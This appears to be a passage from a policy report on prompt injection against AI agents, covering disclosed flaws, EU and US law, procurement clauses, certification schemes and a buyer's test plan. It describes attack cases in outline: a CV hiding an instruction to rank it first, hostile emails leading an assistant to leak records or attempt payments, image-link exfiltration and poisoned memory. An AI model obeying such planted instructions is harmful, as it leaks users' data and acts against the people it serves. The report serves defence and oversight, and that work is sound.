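Disclosures also show how quickly a company responds. Salesforce took six weeks to make its main fix for ForcedLeak, Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had left the Cowork flaw unfixed after an earlier report. Such records are a better guide to how a company is likely to handle the next flaw than a low attack success rate at launch.

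A short list of published flaws does not show that a product is secure. Companies that run their software on their own servers can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and a company that encourages researchers to publish will have a longer list than one that discourages them. The details a company discloses about each flaw are more informative: which versions it affected, when it was reported, what the company changed and whether anyone retried the attack after the fix. Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak did not explain the fix, so outside researchers could not judge from it whether a similar attack would still work.

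## What regulators can require developers to document

A law can require a developer to record more than it chooses to publish in a system card, and to show those records to an official. The main laws on large AI developers in the European Union, California and New York do not name prompt injection, so whether they cover it depends on broader terms such as "cybersecurity" and "catastrophic risk".

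| Law | Who has to write | What they write | Who can see it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that sells the system | A technical file with test reports, and instructions for customers | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Records of adversarial tests and serious incidents | The European Commission | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
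| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | EU and national cybersecurity bodies | September 2026 for reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A safety framework, a report on each new model and incident reports | The public and state officials | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as in California | The public and state officials | January 2027 |

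The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require the most detail about an agent's security, but they do not apply yet and will not cover most office assistants.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

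The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives employment decisions, education, credit and law enforcement as examples. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applicants. The agent reads CVs, looks up the applicants' public web pages, ranks the candidates and emails those it rejects. An applicant could hide an instruction in their CV for the agent to rank it first.

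Under the cybersecurity duty in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must address poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The list does not include prompt injection by name. The hidden sentence still falls under the general duty because the applicant has no authority to change the ranking. The sentence is probably also an input designed to cause a mistake.

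Article 15 is much less clear about how much resistance a provider must achieve. It requires defences to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but sets no maximum attack success rate and does not specify how many attempts a tester should allow. A provider that measured a 4% success rate within 15 attempts could not tell from the article whether that was good enough. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", which may or may not include resistance to attack. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in Article 15 and its equivalent for general-purpose models.

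Under Article 11, the provider must prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. For the hiring agent, the entries that bear on injection might look like this:

| Annex IV entry | What the provider could record |
|---|---|
| Interaction with other software | Connections to the mail server, the applicant database and the web |
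| Pre-trained systems and third-party tools | The rented model, its version and every MCP server |
| Design choices and trade-offs | Why the ranking model reads whole CVs, when a quarantined model could extract a few fields |
| Test procedures, logs and signed reports | Attack success rates, the number of attempts and the share of honest CVs wrongly flagged |
| Cybersecurity measures | Detectors, permissions, the sandbox and checks on outgoing email |
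| Changes during the system's life | Each change of model, with the results of the repeated tests |
| Monitoring after release | How staff search the logs for successful injections |

The right-hand column is more specific than Annex IV, which on defences requires providers to document only the "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider might try to satisfy that requirement with a single paragraph.

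The entry on testing is stricter. It covers the metrics for all the requirements in that part of the Act, including those in Article 15, and requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that ran five attack tests therefore could not file only the best result. But the annex does not specify how to attack the agent, so a provider could run AgentDojo's old fixed attack and file a signed report showing an attack success rate near zero.

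Customers receive some of this information too. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect it. If the hiring agent resists instructions hidden in typed CVs but often obeys those in scanned ones, an employer should learn this from the instructions for use. That would be more useful than an average from a system card.

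### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to apply to hiring systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' main reasons were delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the substance of Article 15.

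Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without a technical file. Developers replace the underlying model so often that most agents may not stay exempt for long, but the regulation does not settle whether a new model counts as a significant change. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

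Harmonised standards matter because Article 15 is so general. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. A provider without such a standard must describe its own solutions in detail in the technical file. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late. If a standard required adaptive attacks and a set number of attempts, the signed test reports would be far easier to compare than under Article 15 alone.

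Some providers will be able to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The EU's Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system that meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15, so far as the provider's declaration of conformity covers them. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the Act was written for digital products in general, so a provider could follow it carefully on passwords, encryption and updates while giving little attention to hostile text. An authority that accepts this route should check whether the provider's risk assessment covers prompt injection.

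### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of what products other companies build with them. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities could significantly affect the EU market or the public, and the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

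- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep records of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Cooley, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

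These duties do not clearly cover prompt injection. The cybersecurity duty protects the model, for instance against theft of its weights, but it does not obviously protect an employee whose assistant has read a hostile email. The duty to run adversarial tests covers injection only if injection creates a systemic risk, which the leak of a single personnel record does not.

Prompt injection can reasonably be treated as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", and an injection that works on one widely used model may work in thousands of products built on it. In Gray Swan's competition, one family of attacks succeeded against nine models. A model developer could reply that the damage depends on each product's permissions, which it does not control. Article 55 does not resolve this disagreement.

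Most large developers show that they comply through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter commits a developer to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to send the AI Office a report on each model. For every model, signatories have to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, which could include prompt injection. The chapter's security measures are mainly meant to stop people stealing the model's weights.

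The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Developers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Signing does not prove compliance, because codes of practice do not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The European Union's Omnibus requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether each code is adequate.

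Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the records that developers must make under Article 55, as well as any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

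The AI Office may test a model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or to its source code.

The Commission could use these powers to get information that system cards omit. If it considered prompt injection relevant to systemic risk, it could ask Anthropic which scenario accounted for all the successful computer-use attacks on Claude Opus 5 in July, and request the transcripts. The answer would probably stay private, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers submit.

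### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers of products with digital elements must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
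|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure being available | Within a month |

Companies submit these reports through a single online platform. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) that organisations supporting open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. This could affect the open-source MCP servers that many agents use.

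The Act covers software that people install, such as a desktop assistant or a browser extension, and the maker's own online services that the software needs to work. It may not cover an assistant that exists only as a website.

An injection can count as an exploited vulnerability because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. But developers must report one only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. EchoLeak would probably not have triggered this duty had it been in force in 2025, because Microsoft reported no affected customers. PromptArmor's demonstration against Claude Cowork probably would not have triggered it either. Officials will learn from the reports which attacks criminals use, but researchers found most of the publicly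 known injection flaws.

It is also hard to decide when a manufacturer has become aware of an exploited injection. A hijacked assistant leaves a log of ordinary tool calls, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint about a strange payment. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that such a complaint, or a media report, can start the reporting period. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems, but under the Commission's guidance of July 2026 they must report those they learn of, even after support has ended. A company that keeps poor logs will become aware of fewer attacks and so have fewer to report.

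The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then need a technical file that includes a cybersecurity risk assessment, and authorities will be able to demand the file. For many assistants that are not high-risk under the AI Act, this will be the first security file that EU law requires.

### Two agents compared

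EU authorities can demand very different documents about the office assistant and the hiring agent, even though the two may use the same model, face the same attacks and have almost the same tools.

| Document | Office assistant | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical file and test reports | Not required | From 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions that give the tested level of cybersecurity | Not required | From 2 December 2027 |
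| Adversarial tests of the underlying model | Now, if the model has systemic risk | Now, if the model has systemic risk |
| Reports of exploited vulnerabilities | Now, if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product | Now, if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product |
| Cyber Resilience Act risk assessment | From December 2027, if that Act covers the product | From December 2027, if that Act covers the product |

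From December 2027, an authority will be able to demand the whole Annex IV file for the hiring agent. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, it can also have full access to the training and testing data, so far as its task requires. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted the other evidence or found it insufficient. National bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to get documents through this authority. An equality commission, for example, might do so if injected CVs had pushed qualified applicants down the ranking.

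The responsible authority depends on who built the model. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office the sole supervisor where one company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. Exceptions cover areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts, but not hiring. If a small firm built the agent on a rented model, a national authority would supervise it. If that authority could not get information it needed that only the model's developer had, it could ask the AI Office, which would have to supply what it considered relevant within 30 days.

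The small firm has the same difficulty when it writes its file, because it cannot describe how somebody else trained the model to resist injection. The Act therefore requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model, so the provider would have to examine an open-source MCP server itself.

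Some providers of hiring tools may argue that their system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow, low-risk task. They have to document that assessment before the product goes on sale, and authorities can ask for it. The provider of this agent cannot make that argument, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling.

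The office assistant's provider does not have to write an Annex IV file, because summarising mail and searching files are not uses the AI Act lists as high-risk. The Act's transparency rules do apply. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and to put machine-readable marks on generated content. A record of compliance with these rules would not cover the assistant's resistance to hostile email.

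If the assistant's provider also built its model, the AI Office could still investigate. Under the European Union's Omnibus, it can send a "simple request", which the company may decline to answer, or a formal decision, which the company must obey. It can also inspect premises, order the company to keep documents, and enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. But it can use these powers only to check compliance with the AI Act, and few of the Act's duties for an ordinary office assistant concern security. If the assistant had leaked personal data, a data-protection authority might obtain more, because EU privacy law separately requires companies to secure such data.

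An employer that gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose, such as ranking applicants, becomes its provider under the Act and takes on the documentation duties. The original provider must then supply the employer with technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing. For an agent, the known failure modes should include the kinds of prompt injection that still work.

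The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably add this restriction to their terms. An employer that ignored it would have to document the security of a product it did not build, with no right to the original provider's help.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

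The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes ordinary prompt injection. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attacker who hijacked 80 office assistants would have to cause more than $12.5 million in damage per victim, on average, to reach the financial threshold.

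An injection that spread between agents and shut down hospitals or banks could meet the definition, so a developer that took this possibility seriously would have reason to discuss injection in its framework. But SB 53 does not require the developer to publish an attack success rate for an agent that reads email, and its cybersecurity provisions concern theft of the model's weights.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 and has much the same gap. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The amendments create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

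Federal consumer-protection law has no such threshold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about security. If a company advertised its assistant as immune to prompt injection after attacks had succeeded in its own tests, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive and demand the test results. It can also order companies to answer detailed questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing, as it did with several makers of companion chatbots in September 2025. But this power is most useful for obtaining documents that already exist, and no general federal rule requires developers to test their agents for prompt injection or keep the results.

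The federal government's June 2026 framework for examining models before release is voluntary, so it does not by itself give officials a right to demand a developer's prompt injection tests.

### Guidance without legal force

The official documents that address prompt injection most directly are voluntary. The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. One of its 13 principles is to document data, models and prompts. Under this principle, developers should keep an audit trail of the system's design, including its limitations and likely failures, and a log of changes to the system prompt. For the office assistant, such a log would help investigators tell whether an attack began to work after someone edited the prompt.

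The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a provider that follows it is not presumed to meet Article 15. The provider could still cite it in its Annex IV file, which can list "other relevant standards".

In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines direct and indirect prompt injection and discusses the risk to agents. It gives testers and lawyers a shared vocabulary but no instructions on what to record. NIST's planned control overlays are more practical. Each adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, and in August 2025 the agency proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The catalogue already contains controls for access, logging and testing, so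 a company could document an agent's defences in the format it uses for its other software.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, so it applies to both the company that built the office assistant and the employer that runs it. Its subjects include risks from an agent's components, its connections to other software and its own behaviour, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*.

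Guidance of this kind can gain some legal weight over time. Article 15 requires "appropriate" security, and the FTC has often asked whether a company's precautions were reasonable. A developer that ignored a risk after six national agencies had published advice on it would find it harder to defend its choices under either test.

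## What buyers can require and how they can check it

The AI Act does not require the office assistant's provider to write a technical file, so an employer that wants evidence of the assistant's security has to ask for it during the purchase. The employer has the most influence before it signs, because afterwards it has only the rights in the contract, while the supplier can keep changing the model, tools and safeguards.

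### Questionnaires, contract terms and the right to test

Many purchases start with a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, publishes one for AI services, the AI-CAIQ, which its *STAR Registry Listing for Trustethica* (2026) describes as a set of yes-or-no questions. Such forms make suppliers easy to compare but reveal little about their defences against injection. A supplier could truthfully answer that it defends against injection whether it checks provenance labels before every tool call or has only added one warning to the system prompt. It is better to ask for measured results and the test conditions. VentureBeat advises buyers to request attack success rates for each kind of work, including results for repeated attempts, and to count a missing answer as a risk.

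A completed questionnaire describes the product only on the day it was filled in, so the buyer can attach the answers to the contract and require notice when one of them stops being true. The buyer can also reserve the right to attack a test copy of the assistant, and require the supplier to report incidents. If the contract defines incidents as actual losses only, the supplier need not report that a hostile email made the assistant attempt a payment that the bank refused. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, would class that event as a "near miss", and the contract can require notice of near misses too.

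Few buyers can negotiate all of this. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, written about an early draft of a US purchasing rule, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to a federal department. The draft would have made the company responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though the company used that provider under standard online terms it could not change. A small employer buying from a large supplier has the same problem, but it can still choose another product or buy the assistant without the tools it considers risky.

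Suppliers also withhold details, either as trade secrets or because attackers could use them. The second reason is sound for flaws that have not yet been fixed. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for one of its AI products describes the tests and their scope but omits the vulnerabilities and findings. A buyer can offer to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can ask how many attacks succeeded, what each one achieved and when the supplier fixed the cause. The supplier can answer these questions without revealing the text of any attack.

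### What government buyers ask for

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies in memoranda. Two from April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, replaced the previous administration's, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A third, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), has applied to new purchases of language models since December 2025. Under it, agencies should also add its terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

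M-26-04 is of limited use for security because its two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, but it does give agencies a reason to request documents. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes its standard as "enough information for an agency to assess a vendor's risk management actions". Agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. This restriction barely limits security testing, since agencies can attack the finished assistant without the weights. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies should identify which transparency requirements are important enough to justify ending a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a failure.

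The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for the whole federal government, has written more specific terms in clause GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which is binding policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers agents as well as chatbots and overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure.

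| Subject | What the supplier must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker protection | Give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens guardrails, with the evaluation approach and the negative effects found | The change may already have happened |
| Tests by the buyer | Make best efforts to let the government run automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it | Automated benchmarks may miss what a skilled human attacker would find |
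| New models | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | If another company retires the model, the supplier must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new one |
| Agent records | Supply a summary of recorded actions, model routing and retrieval sources | It covers only what the system records |
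| Violations | Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | A successful injection is not necessarily a violation |

According to Will, the government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could use that last category to test for prompt injection. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, which would be useful during an attack.

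Buyers have little time to test a new model before the old one is retired. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A buyer that took a month to hire testers and another to run and repeat their attacks would have used the whole notice period. OpenAI planned to close its Evals testing service on the same day, so customers who kept their tests there also had to move them. A buyer should therefore keep its own copy of its test cases.

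GSA's revisions made the clause easier for suppliers to accept. The June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If even the federal government made this concession, a private buyer should expect to make it too.

Cloud services that hold federal data generally also need authorisation under FedRAMP, which assesses them against NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Defence contractors must also follow rules on protecting military information. Such a review may not have covered prompt injection, so a buyer should ask whether it included the agent and each of its tools.

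The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but a public body could require it, or the European standard based on it, EN 304 223, in a tender. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, under that standard the developer should test a system before release and the operator should test it again before deployment. The second test can include the buyer's own mailboxes and permissions.

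### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and the CSA scheme

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion on a supplier's general controls, such as those over who can access customers' data and how staff approve software changes. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents. A supplier could encrypt every mailbox, promptly remove former employees' access and get a clean report, even if its assistant followed malicious instructions in the emails it read.

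ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors look at matters such as policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says the certificate "demonstrates the management system exists". A company could measure a 40% attack success rate, record it properly, have a manager accept the risk and still conform.

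CSA's scheme uses the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security controls. At level 1, a supplier publishes its answers to the AI-CAIQ questionnaire without an outside audit, and can add a badge if the answers pass an automated check. Level 2 involves an independent assessment. CSA promotes the badge to suppliers as a way to stand out from competitors, so a buyer should find out which level a listing has reached.

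The Cloud Security Alliance's instructions to auditors are more useful to a buyer than the badge. Its *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to check whether a supplier's SOC 2 or similar report covered AI-specific risks, and to look for records of attack tests by independent specialists. A buyer can ask the supplier about both in a single email. HITRUST, another certification body, covers prompt injection and output encoding in its AI security assessment. Buyers need the test results for these schemes too, because two suppliers can have the same control in place but differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

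### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a standard AIUC launched in 2025, comes closest to what a buyer of agents needs. Requirement B001 calls for a programme that tests "resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts". Under D004, outside experts must test the agent's tool calls at least every three months for unauthorised actions and access to restricted information. Other requirements cover unsafe output, logs and limits on data access.

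B001 sets no maximum attack success rate, so the certificate shows that somebody tested the agent, but a buyer still has to ask how well it did. AIUC describes some of the most useful evidence as optional, including system documentation and the record of which duties belong to the supplier and which to the customer. Human approval for sensitive tools is only a supplementary control.

Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. If the supplier had certified the office assistant without its email-sending tool, the employer could learn almost nothing from the certificate about the attack that concerns it most. Zeltser recommends getting the exact tools and model versions in writing, along with evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

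Several companies profit from the scheme. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The supplier chooses its auditor, and audit firms such as BSI charge for reviewing policies and operational controls. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders respond that an insurer loses money when the agents it certified fail. This does give AIUC a reason to be strict, but how strong a reason depends on how much it earns from certificates and how much it could have to pay in claims.

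Nobody can yet tell from public evidence whether certified agents suffer fewer successful injections. A comparison with uncertified agents would help, as would an insurer's record of claims. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argues for outside assurance but provides neither. It discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can itself create false confidence. In July, CSA began displaying an AIUC-1 trustmark in its registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The trustmark makes certified suppliers easier to find but adds no new test.

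### A request for the office assistant

An employer could send the supplier the following request. Each row covers one layer of defence.

| Layer | Document to ask for | Test that would check it | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts per scenario, with safeguards on, for the exact model and any fallback | An independent attacker gets 15 attempts in each of the employer's own scenarios | One average with no number of attempts, or figures for a different model |
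| Detectors | False-positive rate on ordinary business email, and the threshold used | Process a month of harmless mail at the setting used in the attack test | "No false alarms", with no sample size |
| System design | Data-flow diagram showing where outsiders' text enters and every route out | Follow a marked phrase from a test email through the logs | A diagram that leaves out web requests and images |
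| Permissions | List of tools, with the credentials and limits of each | Ask the assistant openly to do something the list forbids | A limit that exists only in the system prompt |
| Approval | A picture of each approval prompt and a list of the actions that trigger it | Check that the prompt shows the real recipient and the full content | A prompt that names only the tool |
| Third-party tools | Inventory with versions, owners and review dates | Change the description of a test tool and see whether the assistant still accepts it | Users can connect any server without review |
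| Output | List of programs that display or execute the answers, with the approved addresses | Have the assistant return a harmless image link to a server the employer controls, and look for a request | The supplier relies on the model not to write such links |
| Memory | Rules on what the assistant saves and how it labels the source | Save a false address from an outside email, then ask for the address in a new session | Saved notes have no record of their source |
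| Procedures | Retest policy, incident log and list of known gaps | Compare the model version in the last test report with the one now in use | "We have no known gaps" |

The answer in the last row should worry a buyer because attackers have succeeded against every model in large public tests. A supplier that reports no known gaps has probably either not looked hard enough or chosen not to tell its customers what it found.

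The employer needs the supplier's written permission before it attacks a hosted product. It can then run the main test like this:

1. Create a test account with the same permissions and safeguards as a real employee's. Fill it with harmless mail and a fake personnel record that contains a unique reference number.
2. Have an independent tester write hostile emails and revise them after each failure, up to the agreed number of attempts.
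3. Search sent mail, web requests and displayed answers for the reference number, including encoded forms of it. This catches a leak that the assistant's own summary does not mention.
4. Run ordinary tasks in the same account, and count wrongful blocks, unfinished tasks and approval prompts.
5. Keep the successful attacks and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the system.

An employer that cannot afford to hire someone to attack the assistant should start by checking its permissions and output. These checks require no skill in writing injections, and failures are easy to interpret. If the assistant can send mail to an unapproved address when an employee asks it to, an email containing injected instructions may be able to make it do the same.

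Suppose the supplier reports that attackers succeeded in two of 40 scenarios within 15 attempts, and that the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary emails. A company-wide assistant that reads 40,000 emails a day would raise about 80 false alarms a day. A large firm could probably manage that if the detector attached a warning, but not if each alarm needed a manager's attention. The employer should ask what happened in the two scenarios. If the attacker only distorted a summary, the employer might accept the risk. If the assistant sent a record outside the company, the employer should leave out the email-sending tool, or restrict it to approved recipients, until the supplier has fixed the problem and repeated the test.

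VentureBeat suggests checking a supplier's claims against independent attack results for 30 days before using an agent more widely. For the office assistant, that could mean a month in which it drafts replies but cannot send them.

### An inventory of models, tools and dependencies

A test result is useful only if the buyer knows which system the tester attacked. Some suppliers provide a list of components, sometimes called an AI bill of materials. For the office assistant, it might have these entries:

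```
Model          name, version, fallback model, retirement date
Instructions   version of the system prompt
Safeguards     detector versions and thresholds
Tools          owner, version, permissions, date of last review
Data sources   mailboxes and folders, and which outsiders can write to them
Memory         what the assistant saves, and for how long
Outputs        programs that receive its answers, approved addresses
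```

For high-risk uses, AIUC recommends recording similar details and the points where a person must approve an action. It also recommends new tests after certain changes, including changes to permissions and approval thresholds. The buyer can limit each retest to the defences that the change affects. For example, if the supplier lets the calendar tool send invitations, the employer should repeat the permission and leak tests but need not recheck how a web page displays the assistant's summaries.

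An inventory does not show that any component is safe. It also goes out of date, so the contract should require the supplier to update it before making any change whose timing the supplier controls.

AIUC advises buyers to rely on logs of tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, and to treat the model's explanation of its reasoning as unverified. GSA's clause similarly describes its summary of an agent's actions as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An employer investigating a leaked record needs to know which email the assistant read and what it sent afterwards. Zava suggests retrieving one such log during a trial to find out what is missing.

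### Who is responsible, and who pays for a successful injection

Three organisations usually share control of the office assistant. The model's developer trains it to resist injection. The application builder chooses the tools, detectors and output checks. The employer decides which mailboxes and files to connect, which extra servers to allow and who may approve an action. According to Tripwire, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) matrix defines obligations for each role. The employer's responsibility continues after the purchase. CSA's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* calls for an independent assessment of customers' AI operations at least once a year, including the services they buy from others.

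Problems arise when one organisation assumes another has dealt with a risk. The builder may rely on a developer's system card that did not cover the builder's tools, or the employer may rely on the builder's certificate after connecting a new server. AIUC proposes telling financial institutions that certificates and system cards do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured. GSA's clause addresses part of the problem by requiring the supplier to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the customer sets up the system.

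The contract also determines who pays for a successful attack. Software contracts often limit the builder's liability to one year's fees. If those fees are £30,000 and a hostile email makes an assistant send £200,000 to a fraudster, the employer would bear at least £170,000 of the loss, even if the builder admitted fault. The builder might recover little from the model's developer, especially if it had accepted the developer's standard online terms.

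The builder may deny fault, arguing that the assistant worked as described, that the employer had permitted it to make payments, and that no known defence stops every injection. The employer can prepare for this dispute by tying liability to facts both sides can verify. For example, the contract could set a higher liability limit for losses that result from a gap the builder knew about and did not disclose, or from a safeguard it switched off without notice.

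In federal contracts, GSA limits a supplier's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the value of the affected order when the government ends a contract for cause. This limit does not settle who pays for money or data lost to an attacker.

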